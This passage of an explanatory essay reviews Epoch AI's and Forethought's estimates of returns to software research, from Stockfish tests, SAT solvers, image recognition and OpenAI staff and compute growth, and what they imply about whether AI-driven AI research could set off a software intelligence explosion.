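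Parker Whitfill has raised what may be the most damaging objection. The 2024 statistical model treats software quality as a function of the date alone, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best methods, the model will attribute gains from software to computing power and underestimate software progress. The model can also overestimate progress, for example if laboratories with better methods make up more of the data in later years, because the change in the sample will look like progress. Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reports for Epoch AI that true growth could be as much as nine times slower, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." Growth nine times slower than 3× a year would be about 13% a year.

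Comparing only two models can give a wrong estimate of how fast AI software improves. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Most likely, xAI had used its compute less efficiently. Treating the difference as a trend would imply a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

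All the estimates also assume that a software improvement saves the same share of computing power in small training runs as in large ones. Retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contradict this assumption.

### Cheaper training and cheaper running

Most of these figures are for training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the cost of running it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) calls the rate of progress in running efficiency an open question.

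Gains in training efficiency only partly carry over to running a model. The compute needed to run a model depends largely on its size, and a method that gets the same result from less training text doesn't change that size. The 2024 analysis attributed most of the progress to better use of data and little to smaller models, although Ho regards that split as weak evidence. Developers can still use training gains to reduce running compute by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running compute tenfold this way takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute. At that rate, a 3× gain in training efficiency would let developers cut running compute by between 1.7× and 3×.

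Another measure, sample efficiency, tracks how much data or experience a system needs to learn something. A 2021 study by Dorner, which Ho and colleagues cite, looked at programs that learn video games and simulated physical tasks by trial and error. The best programs' sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. A program that needs fewer attempts can still use more computing power if it does more calculation on each one.

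The best direct evidence on running efficiency comes from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the cost of achieving a given test score fell. It calculates the cost of a test by multiplying the amount of text a model read and wrote during the test by the lowest available price for that model, using prices from various dates between April 2024 and November 2025.

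Prices also depend on profit margins and the cost of chips. To limit the effect of margins, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year before the hardware adjustment and 3.22 after it, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. A mathematics test gave almost the same result, 3.28.

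The GPQA estimate uses 35 data points and depends on which models are included. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. They reasoned that cost-conscious buyers would ignore such models, and that developers may have designed them for something else, such as speed. But the rule also removes examples of no progress, which biases the estimate towards finding progress. With all 72 open-weight data points, the estimate is 0.85× a year, with an interval of 0.43× to 1.70×, which is no clear gain.

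The rate also varies with the level of performance. Among all models, before any adjustment for hardware, the price of achieving a score in the highest GPQA band fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest. But the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. The first expert-level AI researcher could therefore be expensive to run, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge.

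Epoch researchers found much larger figures, with the price per unit of text for a fixed level of ability falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. These figures also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, and they don't account for newer models writing more text to answer the same question.

Tadepalli made the newest attempt to combine the evidence in October 2026, giving half the weight to the GPQA price estimate and dividing the rest equally among three training estimates: the 2024 baseline, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for image recognition, and a figure of about 1.1× a year that counts only gains independent of the size of the training run. The combined estimate is 2.5× a year, with a 95% range of about 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli chose the weights by judgement and says that none of the four estimates measures exactly the right thing. Ho's guess of 10× a year for training implies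 two and a half times as many doublings a year as the combined estimate, so with the same data on research effort it would give an *r* two and a half times as high.

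## Epoch researchers' estimates from chess engines, other software and AI laboratories

The denominator of *r* is the growth rate of research effort, so what counts as effort can affect *r* as much as the efficiency estimate does. If efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2 when effort doubles every two years and 0.5 when effort doubles every six months.

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software and for the American economy. Only one of the five, a chess engine, had frequent measurements of both efficiency and effort.

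### Stockfish and its tests

Stockfish is one of the strongest chess programs in the world. It is free, and anyone can read its code and propose changes. Its developers estimate how much each new version adds to its rating on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank human players. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of the available game points.

A chess program also plays better when it has more computing time, because it can examine more positions before each move. Stockfish's developers have measured how many Elo points extra time adds, and Erdil and colleagues used that relationship in reverse. They converted a gain of *D* Elo points into an efficiency gain of:

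exp(*D* ÷ 143)

By this formula, doubling computing time adds 99 points, so a new version that is 99 points stronger should play as well as the old one with half the computing time. This is a gain in running efficiency, the kind of gain the feedback loop depends on. The formula uses the same constant for every year from 2013 to 2024. If doubling computing time added fewer points to the later, stronger versions, the formula understates their progress, and the estimate of *r* is too low.

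Erdil and colleagues measured effort by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's main testing platform. A developer submits changed code, and Fishtest runs test games on many computers to check whether the change helps. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended this measure. It counts ideas that people actually tried, and the daily figures are public. But it gives a clever idea the same weight as a random adjustment. Each test also uses both a developer's idea and computing time, so the resulting *r* describes what happens when both inputs double together. Doubling only the number of ideas would probably achieve less.

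### Fitting the equation to chess

Jones's equation describes smooth progress, but Stockfish improved unevenly. In 2020 its efficiency jumped when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore added random variation to the equation, including occasional large upward jumps. In their version, the amount of testing determines only the expected progress over a period.

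The researchers used maximum likelihood to fit 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, choosing the values of λ, β and the size of the random variation that made the engine's actual history most probable. This method can separate λ from β because testing and efficiency did not rise in step. Whether progress was faster when people ran more tests is evidence about λ, and whether the same number of tests achieved less as the engine improved is evidence about β.

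The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. With these values, doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster, and each doubling of efficiency makes further progress about 28% slower. The ratio of λ to β, *r*, is about 0.83. Erdil and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data and got a standard error of 0.15 for *r*. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, and the chance that *r* is above 1 is roughly one in eight. This calculation accounts for random variation in the data, but not for the possibility that tests are a poor measure of effort or that the equation is wrong.

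Erdil and colleagues also checked whether testing had a detectable effect on progress. A model with no such effect fitted significantly worse, with a *p*-value of 0.004. They then fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and compared how well each predicted the rest. The model that included testing gave the later data about 16 times as high a probability as the other model did, which they regard as only a slight advantage. They placed the cut-off after the 2020 jump because otherwise the comparison would mostly have depended on which model happened to allow for such a jump.

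Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. This ratio is reliable only once growth has settled to a steady rate, which takes a long time when λ and β are as small as they are here. With an *r* of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. In the fitted model, much of Stockfish's progress therefore comes from an early burst that would fade and from lucky jumps.

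Even with good data, the estimates could be wrong, because people may run more tests when they think improvements are within reach. Testing would then be partly a response to expected progress, not only a cause of progress. Economists usually deal with this by finding a variable that changes the amount of research without otherwise affecting progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but didn't find any, and they say the error could go in either direction.

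### Four fields with one growth rate each

For image recognition, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, the only progress data Erdil and colleagues had was an average rate over several years. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A SAT solver determines whether a long list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given number of trucks.

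The researchers measured effort by the number of different people who had published on each subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. One growth rate can't determine both λ and β, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of possible values and gives more weight to those that would make the observed progress likely. Their starting range for *r* had a median of 1, with 90% of the probability between 0.027 and 37.5, and the single observation narrowed it considerably.

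| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Growth ratio | Median *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

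The doubling times for authors follow from the other columns. SAT solvers have the highest *r*, even though they improved much more slowly than image recognition, because the number of people writing about them grew only about a quarter as fast as the solvers' efficiency. If SAT research also drew on ideas from other, faster-growing parts of computer science, the count of authors is too narrow and the true *r* is lower.

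The efficiency figure for SAT solvers is also weak. Erdil and colleagues took the conclusion in a 2020 study's summary, that better software had helped at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The linear programming figure is a ninefold improvement spread evenly over 20 years.

All four medians are above 1, but three of the intervals extend well below it. Epoch AI's summary describes none of the four results as statistically significant, although the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

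The intervals also depend on the starting assumptions, which Erdil and colleagues chose so that steady growth in both effort and efficiency was the typical outcome. This helps explain why the medians are fairly close to the simple growth ratios. In chess, the simple ratio was nearly three times too high, which took 255 measurements to discover. The other fields have only one growth rate each, too little data for the same check. Correcting an error of the same size would leave the estimate for SAT solvers slightly above 1 and put the other three at around 0.5 or lower.

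### The American economy for comparison

All five software estimates are much higher than the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy and the 0.25 in Epoch's replication. The economy's efficiency, measured by how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment (total factor productivity), grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%.

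Bloom and colleagues estimated that effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the typical earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. This gives a rough number of researchers the spending could have paid for. They treated a graduate in 1949 as equivalent to one in 2014, although far fewer people went to university in 1949.

Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the estimated number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They concluded that the data alone give only weak support to the idea that more researchers produced the growth. If one assumes that research does matter, the ratio of 0.25 is fairly stable, with a standard error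 of 0.056.

If research effort drives progress in both cases, the comparison suggests that software has so far given much better returns than the economy as a whole. The economy's low figure doesn't help to determine whether software's returns are above 1, which is harder to establish.

### Why Epoch gave chess the most weight

Epoch AI trusted the chess estimate most because it had the best data. Epoch considered it weak evidence against a software-only intelligence explosion, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. Taking all the fields together, Epoch still found it very plausible that returns to software research are above 1.

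Epoch did not call this strong evidence of a software singularity, mainly because hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. This may be because faster computers let people try more complicated ideas, in which case the high returns might not continue on a fixed stock of chips.

Giving the most weight to the best data is reasonable for estimating the returns in chess, but less clearly so for predicting AI research. A chess engine performs one task with an objective score, and its developers can test a change by playing games. An AI company has to find improvements that work in a model costing millions of dollars to train. The other four fields don't closely resemble AI research either. Image recognition is probably the most similar, but its data measure training efficiency. The reinforcement learning data measure how many attempts a program needs to learn a task.

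### Estimates for language models

Ho and Whitfill applied the same Bayesian method to language models in 2025. They measured effort by counting the papers that OpenAlex classifies under both deep learning and natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They chose papers partly because more productive researchers tend to publish more, which a count of researchers would not reflect.

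Their central estimates of *r* were above 1 for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning. The estimate for language models was the highest, but the intervals for the three fields overlapped a lot. Taken at face value, the language model result is the most direct evidence for an explosion in either study, because it concerns the relevant technology and its whole 90% interval is above 1.

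Ho and Whitfill caution that their estimates assume a constant rate of progress in each field, because, like the earlier study, they had only an average rate for each. They consider the evidence for this assumption weak, since reasoning models may have sped up progress. They also point out that some estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. That is hard to believe when researchers duplicate each other's work. They hope that their estimates of *r*, the ratio of λ to β, are still roughly right even though the data cannot determine λ or β separately.

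Ho and Whitfill's language model estimate also concerns training efficiency. They note that the threshold of 1 then applies exactly only if ten times as much effective training compute makes the AI workforce as productive as ten times as many researchers would, which nobody has established.

### Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth

Counting papers leaves out most of what happens inside an AI company, so another approach is to count its staff. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's staff numbers to estimate that its workforce grew by about 0.85 log points per year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

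A log point is a unit of growth based on the natural logarithm. Growth of one log point multiplies a quantity by about 2.72, and a doubling is 0.69 log points. OpenAI's workforce grew by 0.85 log points a year, which made it about 2.3 times as large each year. Log points are convenient because growth over successive periods can be added. Two doublings are 1.39 log points, twice as much as one, whereas in percentages one doubling is 100% growth and two are 300%.

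Dividing log points by log points gives the same answer as dividing doublings by doublings, which is what the definition of *r* requires. If efficiency triples each year:

*r* = 1.10 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.3

If it rises tenfold, the guess that Ho later gave for Epoch AI:

*r* = 2.30 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 2.7

Using ordinary percentages would distort the result, since growth of 200% or 900% a year in efficiency and 134% in staff would give ratios of 1.5 and 6.7.

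Both values of *r* are above 1, but in both, research effort includes only people. Ho and Whitfill also describe a measure that combines staff with computing power. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew by about 1.3 log points a year, or 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill weight the two inputs by spending, on the assumption that a company in a competitive market spends on each in proportion to what it contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing power's share is 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, adds their equity in the company and includes a wider range of research costs. They use 67%.

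The combined effort then grows by about 1.15 log points a year, and *r* falls to 0.95 if efficiency triples each year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 OpenAI's spending on computing power was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Replacing 3.7-fold growth with threefold, and leaving everything else unchanged, would raise *r* to 1.08, back above the threshold.

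| Measure of effort | Growth in log points a year | *r* if efficiency grows 3× a year | *r* if efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 0.85 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Staff that exactly doubles each year | 0.69 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI staff and computing power | 1.15 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| The same, with computing power growing 3× a year | 1.02 | 1.08 | 2.3 |

The second row matters because Ho and Whitfill describe AI companies as almost doubling their staff each year, which is slower than their figure for OpenAI. None of these values accounts for the computing power that experiments would need during an explosion. Ho and Whitfill think that correcting for this could cut their estimates to a third and put them all below 1.

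### What the counts leave out

Useful ideas often come from outside the field whose papers a researcher is counting. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections", which let information skip past a layer of the network. Ho and Whitfill point out that this technique owes a great deal to image recognition, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work that made language models possible. Adding every image recognition paper would count too much, because most have nothing to do with language.

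Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty with lighting. They had a good record of how the price of light fell, but the fall depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. They couldn't work out which research to count, so they left lighting out of their paper.

A count of one company's staff omits even more, because OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities and competitors. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise *r*. For example, if half of the useful research happened outside the company and grew by only 0.2 log points a year, total effort would at first grow by about 0.53 log points a year instead of 0.85. Assuming efficiency tripled each year, *r* would then be 2.1 instead of 1.3. Ho and Whitfill also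 mention that academic ideas may be less useful because they often fail to work at the scale of the largest models, which would justify a smaller adjustment.

Counts of papers have the opposite gap because they omit research that companies keep secret. If secret research has grown faster than published research, a count of papers understates the growth of research effort and makes the estimate of *r* too high.

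The quality of researchers can change too. A company that more than doubles its staff each year may have to hire people who are less productive or who need months to become useful. Its effective effort then grows more slowly than its headcount, and the true *r* is higher than the ratio. But a company that becomes famous and pays very well may also attract better researchers, which would have the opposite effect. Total headcount also includes salespeople and lawyers, whose numbers may grow at a different rate from those of researchers.

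Measuring effort by spending avoids some of these problems, because better researchers usually cost more. But if several companies compete for the same few hundred experts, salaries can double without any additional research. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but not for the possibility that the last person hired is less productive than average.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort as AI does more of the work. By mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing power a day to run AI agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began keeping track. A headcount from 2026 therefore leaves out a growing part of the research effort, and an *r* calculated from it would be too high. The earlier staff figures are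 less affected because they mostly predate such heavy use of agents.

The staff ratio also combines figures from different periods. OpenAI's staff growth is from the years after late 2022, while the estimate that efficiency triples each year comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. If efficiency has improved faster in recent years, dividing the older rate by the newer staff growth makes *r* too low. The estimate of tenfold growth matches the period better but is much less certain. Even if the dates matched, three years of rapid hiring may be too short for the ratio to stabilize, and the chess example shows how large the resulting error can be.

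Researchers could choose a measure of research effort by testing several and keeping the one that best predicts progress. Erdil and colleagues report that this often fails because no available measure predicts progress significantly better than ignoring research effort. Researchers cannot try this method for language models, because they have only one growth rate.

Even with better measurements, applying Jones's equation to an intelligence explosion would require a large extrapolation. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, the research workforce might grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill say that nobody should be very surprised if the equation is badly wrong under those conditions.

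AI companies hold the most useful missing data. Whitfill and Wu assembled figures on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but outsiders cannot see how much each company improved its algorithms each year. In an exchange with the forum user deep (*All of deep's Comments + Replies*), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls Epoch's 2024 paper "pretty good" but regrets that it doesn't study language models directly. He would like companies to give Epoch confidential figures on algorithmic improvements, staff and the computing power used for experiments. Epoch could then publish only its estimate, so that the details would not help others build more capable AI. Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to agree.

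## Forethought's estimates for AI research

Epoch's figures cover what researchers could measure, which for AI is mostly savings in training. Eth and Davidson started from the same figures and asked how *r* would differ inside an AI company, where better software also makes the models more capable. In March 2025 they guessed that *r* was around 1 to 4, or around 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stopped growing. Five months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) replaced the second guess with a series of explicit adjustments that gave a median of 1.2.

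### The domains behind the first range

Eth and Davidson took five values of *r* from Erdil and colleagues, ranging from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers. They considered the value for image recognition, 1.4, the most relevant because it concerns deep learning, which language models also use, and because it measures savings in computing power. They gave chess less weight partly because they thought the chess programs didn't depend on deep learning, although Stockfish has used a small neural network since 2020.

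Forethought added a sixth value, for algorithms in general. A study of algorithms from across computer science found that the median algorithm family became 28% more efficient each year on very large problems. To estimate research effort, Eth and Davidson used the number of American programming jobs, which grew twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees, which grew 20- to 25-fold. Both correspond to growth of roughly 7% a year, and 28 divided by 7 gives an *r* of about 4. (Converting both rates to doublings, as the definition requires, gives about 3.6.) Eth and Davidson warn that this value should be treated with particular caution. Programmers are a poor proxy for people who invent algorithms, and almost half of the families barely improved, so a slightly different sample could have had a median improvement near zero.

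For language models, Eth and Davidson had a rate of progress but no measure of research effort. Epoch estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, excluding gains from post-training. An informal analysis of prices found that the amount of text a dollar could buy, at a fixed level of performance, doubled every 3.6 months, but that figure includes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a figure between the two, assuming that efficiency doubled every six months for both training and running models. Combining that with the growth of OpenAI's staff would put *r* at about 1.6, but they didn't make this calculation. They relied instead on a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch, which suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

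An *r* of a few would not be unusual for computing. Davidson earlier estimated an *r* of about 7 for computer hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics chips, the kind used for AI, between 2006 and 2022. Those values may be too high because the calculation credits all of the improvement to research, although chip makers also improved through practice and larger production volumes.

### Why they count gains in ability

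Eth and Davidson give several reasons for thinking that efficiency alone understates *r*. Most of AI's growing economic importance over the past decade came from systems doing new things rather than doing old tasks more cheaply. Developers were also much more excited about GPT-4 than about the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Eth and Davidson admit that this comparison is somewhat unfair to efficiency, since more hardware also contributed to the new abilities.

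Forethought couldn't simply add the two kinds of progress, because a developer can't use the same saving both to lower the price and to improve the model. It guessed that including gains in ability might as much as double *r*.

Post-training might raise the estimate by up to another factor of two. Forethought cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year. Anthropic's figure for training algorithms was almost the same, at 2.8-fold. Because the two kinds of improvement multiply, counting both roughly doubles the number of doublings per year.

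Applying both factors in full to the image recognition estimate would give 5.6. Eth and Davidson settled on a range of 1 to 4, then halved it to 0.5 to 2 because AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips couldn't run ever more experiments. They did not calculate the size of this reduction. In a footnote, they estimated a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened. They were reluctant to publish this estimate in case readers became attached to it.

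### The steps from 1.4 to 1.2

In the August paper, *r* refers only to the work of researchers, with the computing power for experiments held constant. Davidson and Houlden reach their median in six steps.

| Step | Change | *r* after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | none | 1.4 | data |
| Smarter AI as well as cheaper AI | × 2 | 2.8 | indirect data, weighted by judgement |
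| Post-training | × 1.45 | 4 | judgement |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | judgement |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | data, with a judgement about what they measure |
| Returns falling by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | mostly judgement |

Davidson and Houlden base the starting value on image recognition data, which they call the best data on the question, whereas Epoch put more trust in chess data. Even at this first step, the 90% interval for this value extends below 1.

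To account for AI getting smarter, Forethought assumes that developers use a twofold gain in training efficiency to train a model with twice as much effective compute, which does better research than the old model. They then estimate how many doublings of the number of copies of the old model would be equally useful. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of how productivity varies among people suggest about 2.5. They chose 2, giving more weight to the experiments. The final median depends heavily on this choice and would be 0.6 if a better model were worth only one doubling of copies.

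The increase for post-training is less well supported. OpenAI used post-training methods to build o1, its first reasoning model, and some of these methods let a model think faster, which could matter a lot. But the gains may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Davidson and Houlden don't derive the factor of 1.45, which is roughly midway between no effect and the doubling that Eth and Davidson had thought possible.

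Forethought then reduces *r* because AI researchers on fixed hardware would no longer get more computing power for experiments each year. It keeps the reduction fairly small, arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies haven't been able to do many more such experiments than before. Post-training research also depends less on large experiments.

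A reduction of a quarter is hard to reconcile with another of Forethought's assumptions, that researchers' work and experiments contribute equally to progress. If useful experiments had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, half of the growth in research input would have come from experiments. Holding experiments constant would then halve *r* to 2, and the remaining steps would lower it to about 0.8. With equal contributions, a reduction of only a quarter implies that useful experiments had grown about a third as fast as the workforce. That may be right if large experiments are the ones that count, but nobody has measured how fast useful experiments grew. The wider dispute about computing power for experiments depends on the same missing data.

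Davidson and Houlden next reduce *r* because past researchers had a growing supply of chips. This let them look for methods that work only at larger scales, where the easy improvements had not yet been found. On fixed hardware, researchers would have no new scales to explore. To estimate the effect, Davidson and Houlden compare OpenAI's 16-month doubling time for image recognition, measured at a fixed level of performance, with the nine months from Erdil and Besiroglu's statistical model. They attribute the whole difference to scale and multiply *r* by 9/16, although the nine-month figure is so uncertain that the two results may be consistent. Without this step, the median for *r* would be 2.1.

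The last reduction accounts for returns worsening before AI takes over the research. Software can't improve forever, and *r* must be zero once it reaches its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can still become about 10 orders of magnitude more efficient (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) and that *r* falls by the same amount with each one. If *r* starts at 1.7, it falls by 0.17 each time. They expect roughly three orders of magnitude by 2030, based on the historical pace of about one every two years, which lowers *r* by 0.5.

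They say the assumption of a steady decline could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if later improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is close to its limit. Under this assumption, an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, before people and weaker AI systems have used up the easier improvements. At Ho's later guess of 10× a year, software would improve by five orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2030, leaving *r* at about 0.85. But evidence of such fast progress would also be a reason to assume a starting *r* above 1.4.

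In a variant of Forethought's model, AI's contribution to research grows gradually over five years. This variant omits the final subtraction, and *r* starts at 1.7, with a range of 0.57 to 5.1, and falls during the simulation.

### Efficiency without smarter AI

Davidson and Houlden recognise that the conversion from smarter AI to extra copies is speculative, so they also estimate *r* for running efficiency alone. They again start from 1.4 and reduce it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency increases running efficiency only two- to fourfold. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to include other ways of saving computing power, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely (quantisation) and sending easy questions to a smaller model. They conclude that *r* is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in ability.

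This check is much less demanding than the main estimate because it leaves out the reductions for experiments, hardware scale and falling returns. Applying all three in the same proportions would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. Some of the reductions might be smaller for running efficiency, since developers can test many ways of improving it on an existing model. Still, the paper doesn't show that reducing the compute needed to run each copy would be enough on its own to sustain an acceleration on fixed hardware.

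### From the median to a 60% chance

Davidson and Houlden set their range for *r* at 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of the median to three times the median. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so *r* is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. About 58% of the probability lies above 1, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

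The 60% therefore follows from the median and the chosen width, and adds no further evidence. The width has little effect, since a range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median would still give a chance of about 54%. The median matters more. Lowering it to 0.8 with the same relative width would reduce the chance to about 40%, and the calculation for experiments shows that one plausible change to one step is enough to lower it that far.

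Davidson is unsure whether *r* exceeds the threshold of 1, and wrote in reply to a reader that it is "quite plausibly already below 1." In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the evidence that software could drive an explosion as preliminary.

### Smarter researchers and more copies

In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter questioned whether it makes sense to count a smarter researcher as several ordinary ones. A few months into an explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances that no number of humans working in parallel could make. Data on human researchers would then be little help in predicting what they could do, because nobody has observed researchers of that ability.

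Davidson agreed that much of the progress, probably most, would come from smarter AI, and explained that the model builds up large differences in ability from small ones. Suppose that a researcher one standard deviation above average, better than about five in six colleagues, is worth three average researchers, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, a researcher almost six standard deviations above average makes progress ten times as fast as an average one, and counts in the model as about 500 average researchers.

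Davidson acknowledges that 500 ordinary researchers might never do what the genius does, and that the model unrealistically assumes extra copies keep helping no matter how many there are. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel. If they do, the result is reasonable as long as each step up in ability remains as valuable as the last, which the human data can't confirm beyond the human range.

The steps could become more valuable. A commenter suggested that an AI more intelligent than anyone before it would easily find many ideas that had been almost impossible for everyone else. Davidson found this interesting and guessed that comparing the very best human researcher with the tenth best would reveal a larger effect than comparing the best with the median.

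But Davidson concluded from his own check that the paper may have given too much weight to gains in ability. The paper's median assumptions imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. A second calculation, which used a survey of researchers at AI companies and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, gave only 2.2 times, although this figure might be higher if developers used the whole gain to make AI smarter rather than to run more or faster copies. If 2.2 replaced four in the paper's model, a doubling of training efficiency would be worth only about 1.1 doublings of copies instead of 2, and the median *r* would fall to about 0.7. So the model may overvalue smarter researchers in the first stages of an explosion, even though the objection that it undervalues them may be right about the distant stages.

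### Guesses behind the numbers

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the paper was far more detailed and formal than its evidence could justify. The commenter argued that many of the inputs were guesses and that casual readers would mistake the statistics for knowledge. For example, the paper suggests that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient than it is in humans. The commenter asked why the upper figure wasn't three thousand or three million, and found no answer in the paper.

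Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing the assumptions down lets other people change them and see how the results differ. The paper also rounds its results to one significant figure and includes a warning not to trust the exact numbers. An earlier draft contained more warnings, which reviewers thought were excessive. Davidson conceded that the estimates of how far software can improve are especially speculative, and removed the word "exactly" from the description of what the paper evaluates.

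Those estimates mainly affect how long an explosion would last, but they also affect *r* through the final subtraction. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for the remaining improvement. Using 6 instead of 10 would lower *r* to about 0.85, and using 16 would raise it to about 1.4. Whether the median falls above or below the threshold can therefore depend on guesswork about the ultimate limits of software.

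Another commenter distrusted combining so many things into a single quantity called "software", and suspected that some factors had been counted twice. This could most easily happen in the steps for ability and post-training. A method that improves how a model reasons after training might be counted both as a better model and as a post-training gain. Davidson and Houlden multiply the two factors, which is correct only if the gains are separate.

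### Fixed performance and fixed hardware

The reduction for hardware scale also has a problem that would make the estimate too low. OpenAI's study measured how much less computing power was needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which Davidson calls "downwards" progress. A software intelligence explosion involves "upwards" progress, in which performance rises while computing power stays constant.

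Reducing the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance will probably hit a limit sooner than improving performance on a fixed, large set of chips. No software could train a human-level system with the computing power that GPT-4 uses to produce one word. If improvement on fixed hardware can continue for longer, the 16-month doubling time understates what AI researchers could achieve on it, and multiplying *r* by 9/16 reduces it too much.

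A commenter raised the distinction when discussing GPT-2, whose level of performance took about 100 times less computing power to reach after three years. The paper had cited the lack of much larger past gains as a reason to doubt that software could improve enormously. Davidson accepted that this argument was weaker because the evidence covered only downwards progress. Davidson knew of no data on upwards progress, but researchers could collect some by training the best model they can today with GPT-2's computing power, then using the scaling trends of 2019 to estimate how much computing power an equally good model would have needed then. This experiment could replace the comparison between the two image recognition studies with a direct measurement.

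### The same data with different adjustments

Forethought and Epoch share most of their data, and they agree that a fixed stock of chips would reduce returns substantially. Ho and Whitfill think correcting for experiments could cut their estimates to a third. Davidson and Houlden make two reductions for hardware, which lower *r* from 4 to 1.7, a little over two-fifths of its original value. The groups therefore disagree less about the size of this effect than their conclusions suggest.

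The larger difference is that Davidson and Houlden multiply *r* by 2.9 before reducing it, to include smarter AI and better post-training. The published Epoch estimates have no equivalent step. Without it, Davidson and Houlden's reductions would lower the same starting value of 1.4 to about 0.4, close to the 0.5 that results from cutting it to a third, as Ho and Whitfill suggest.

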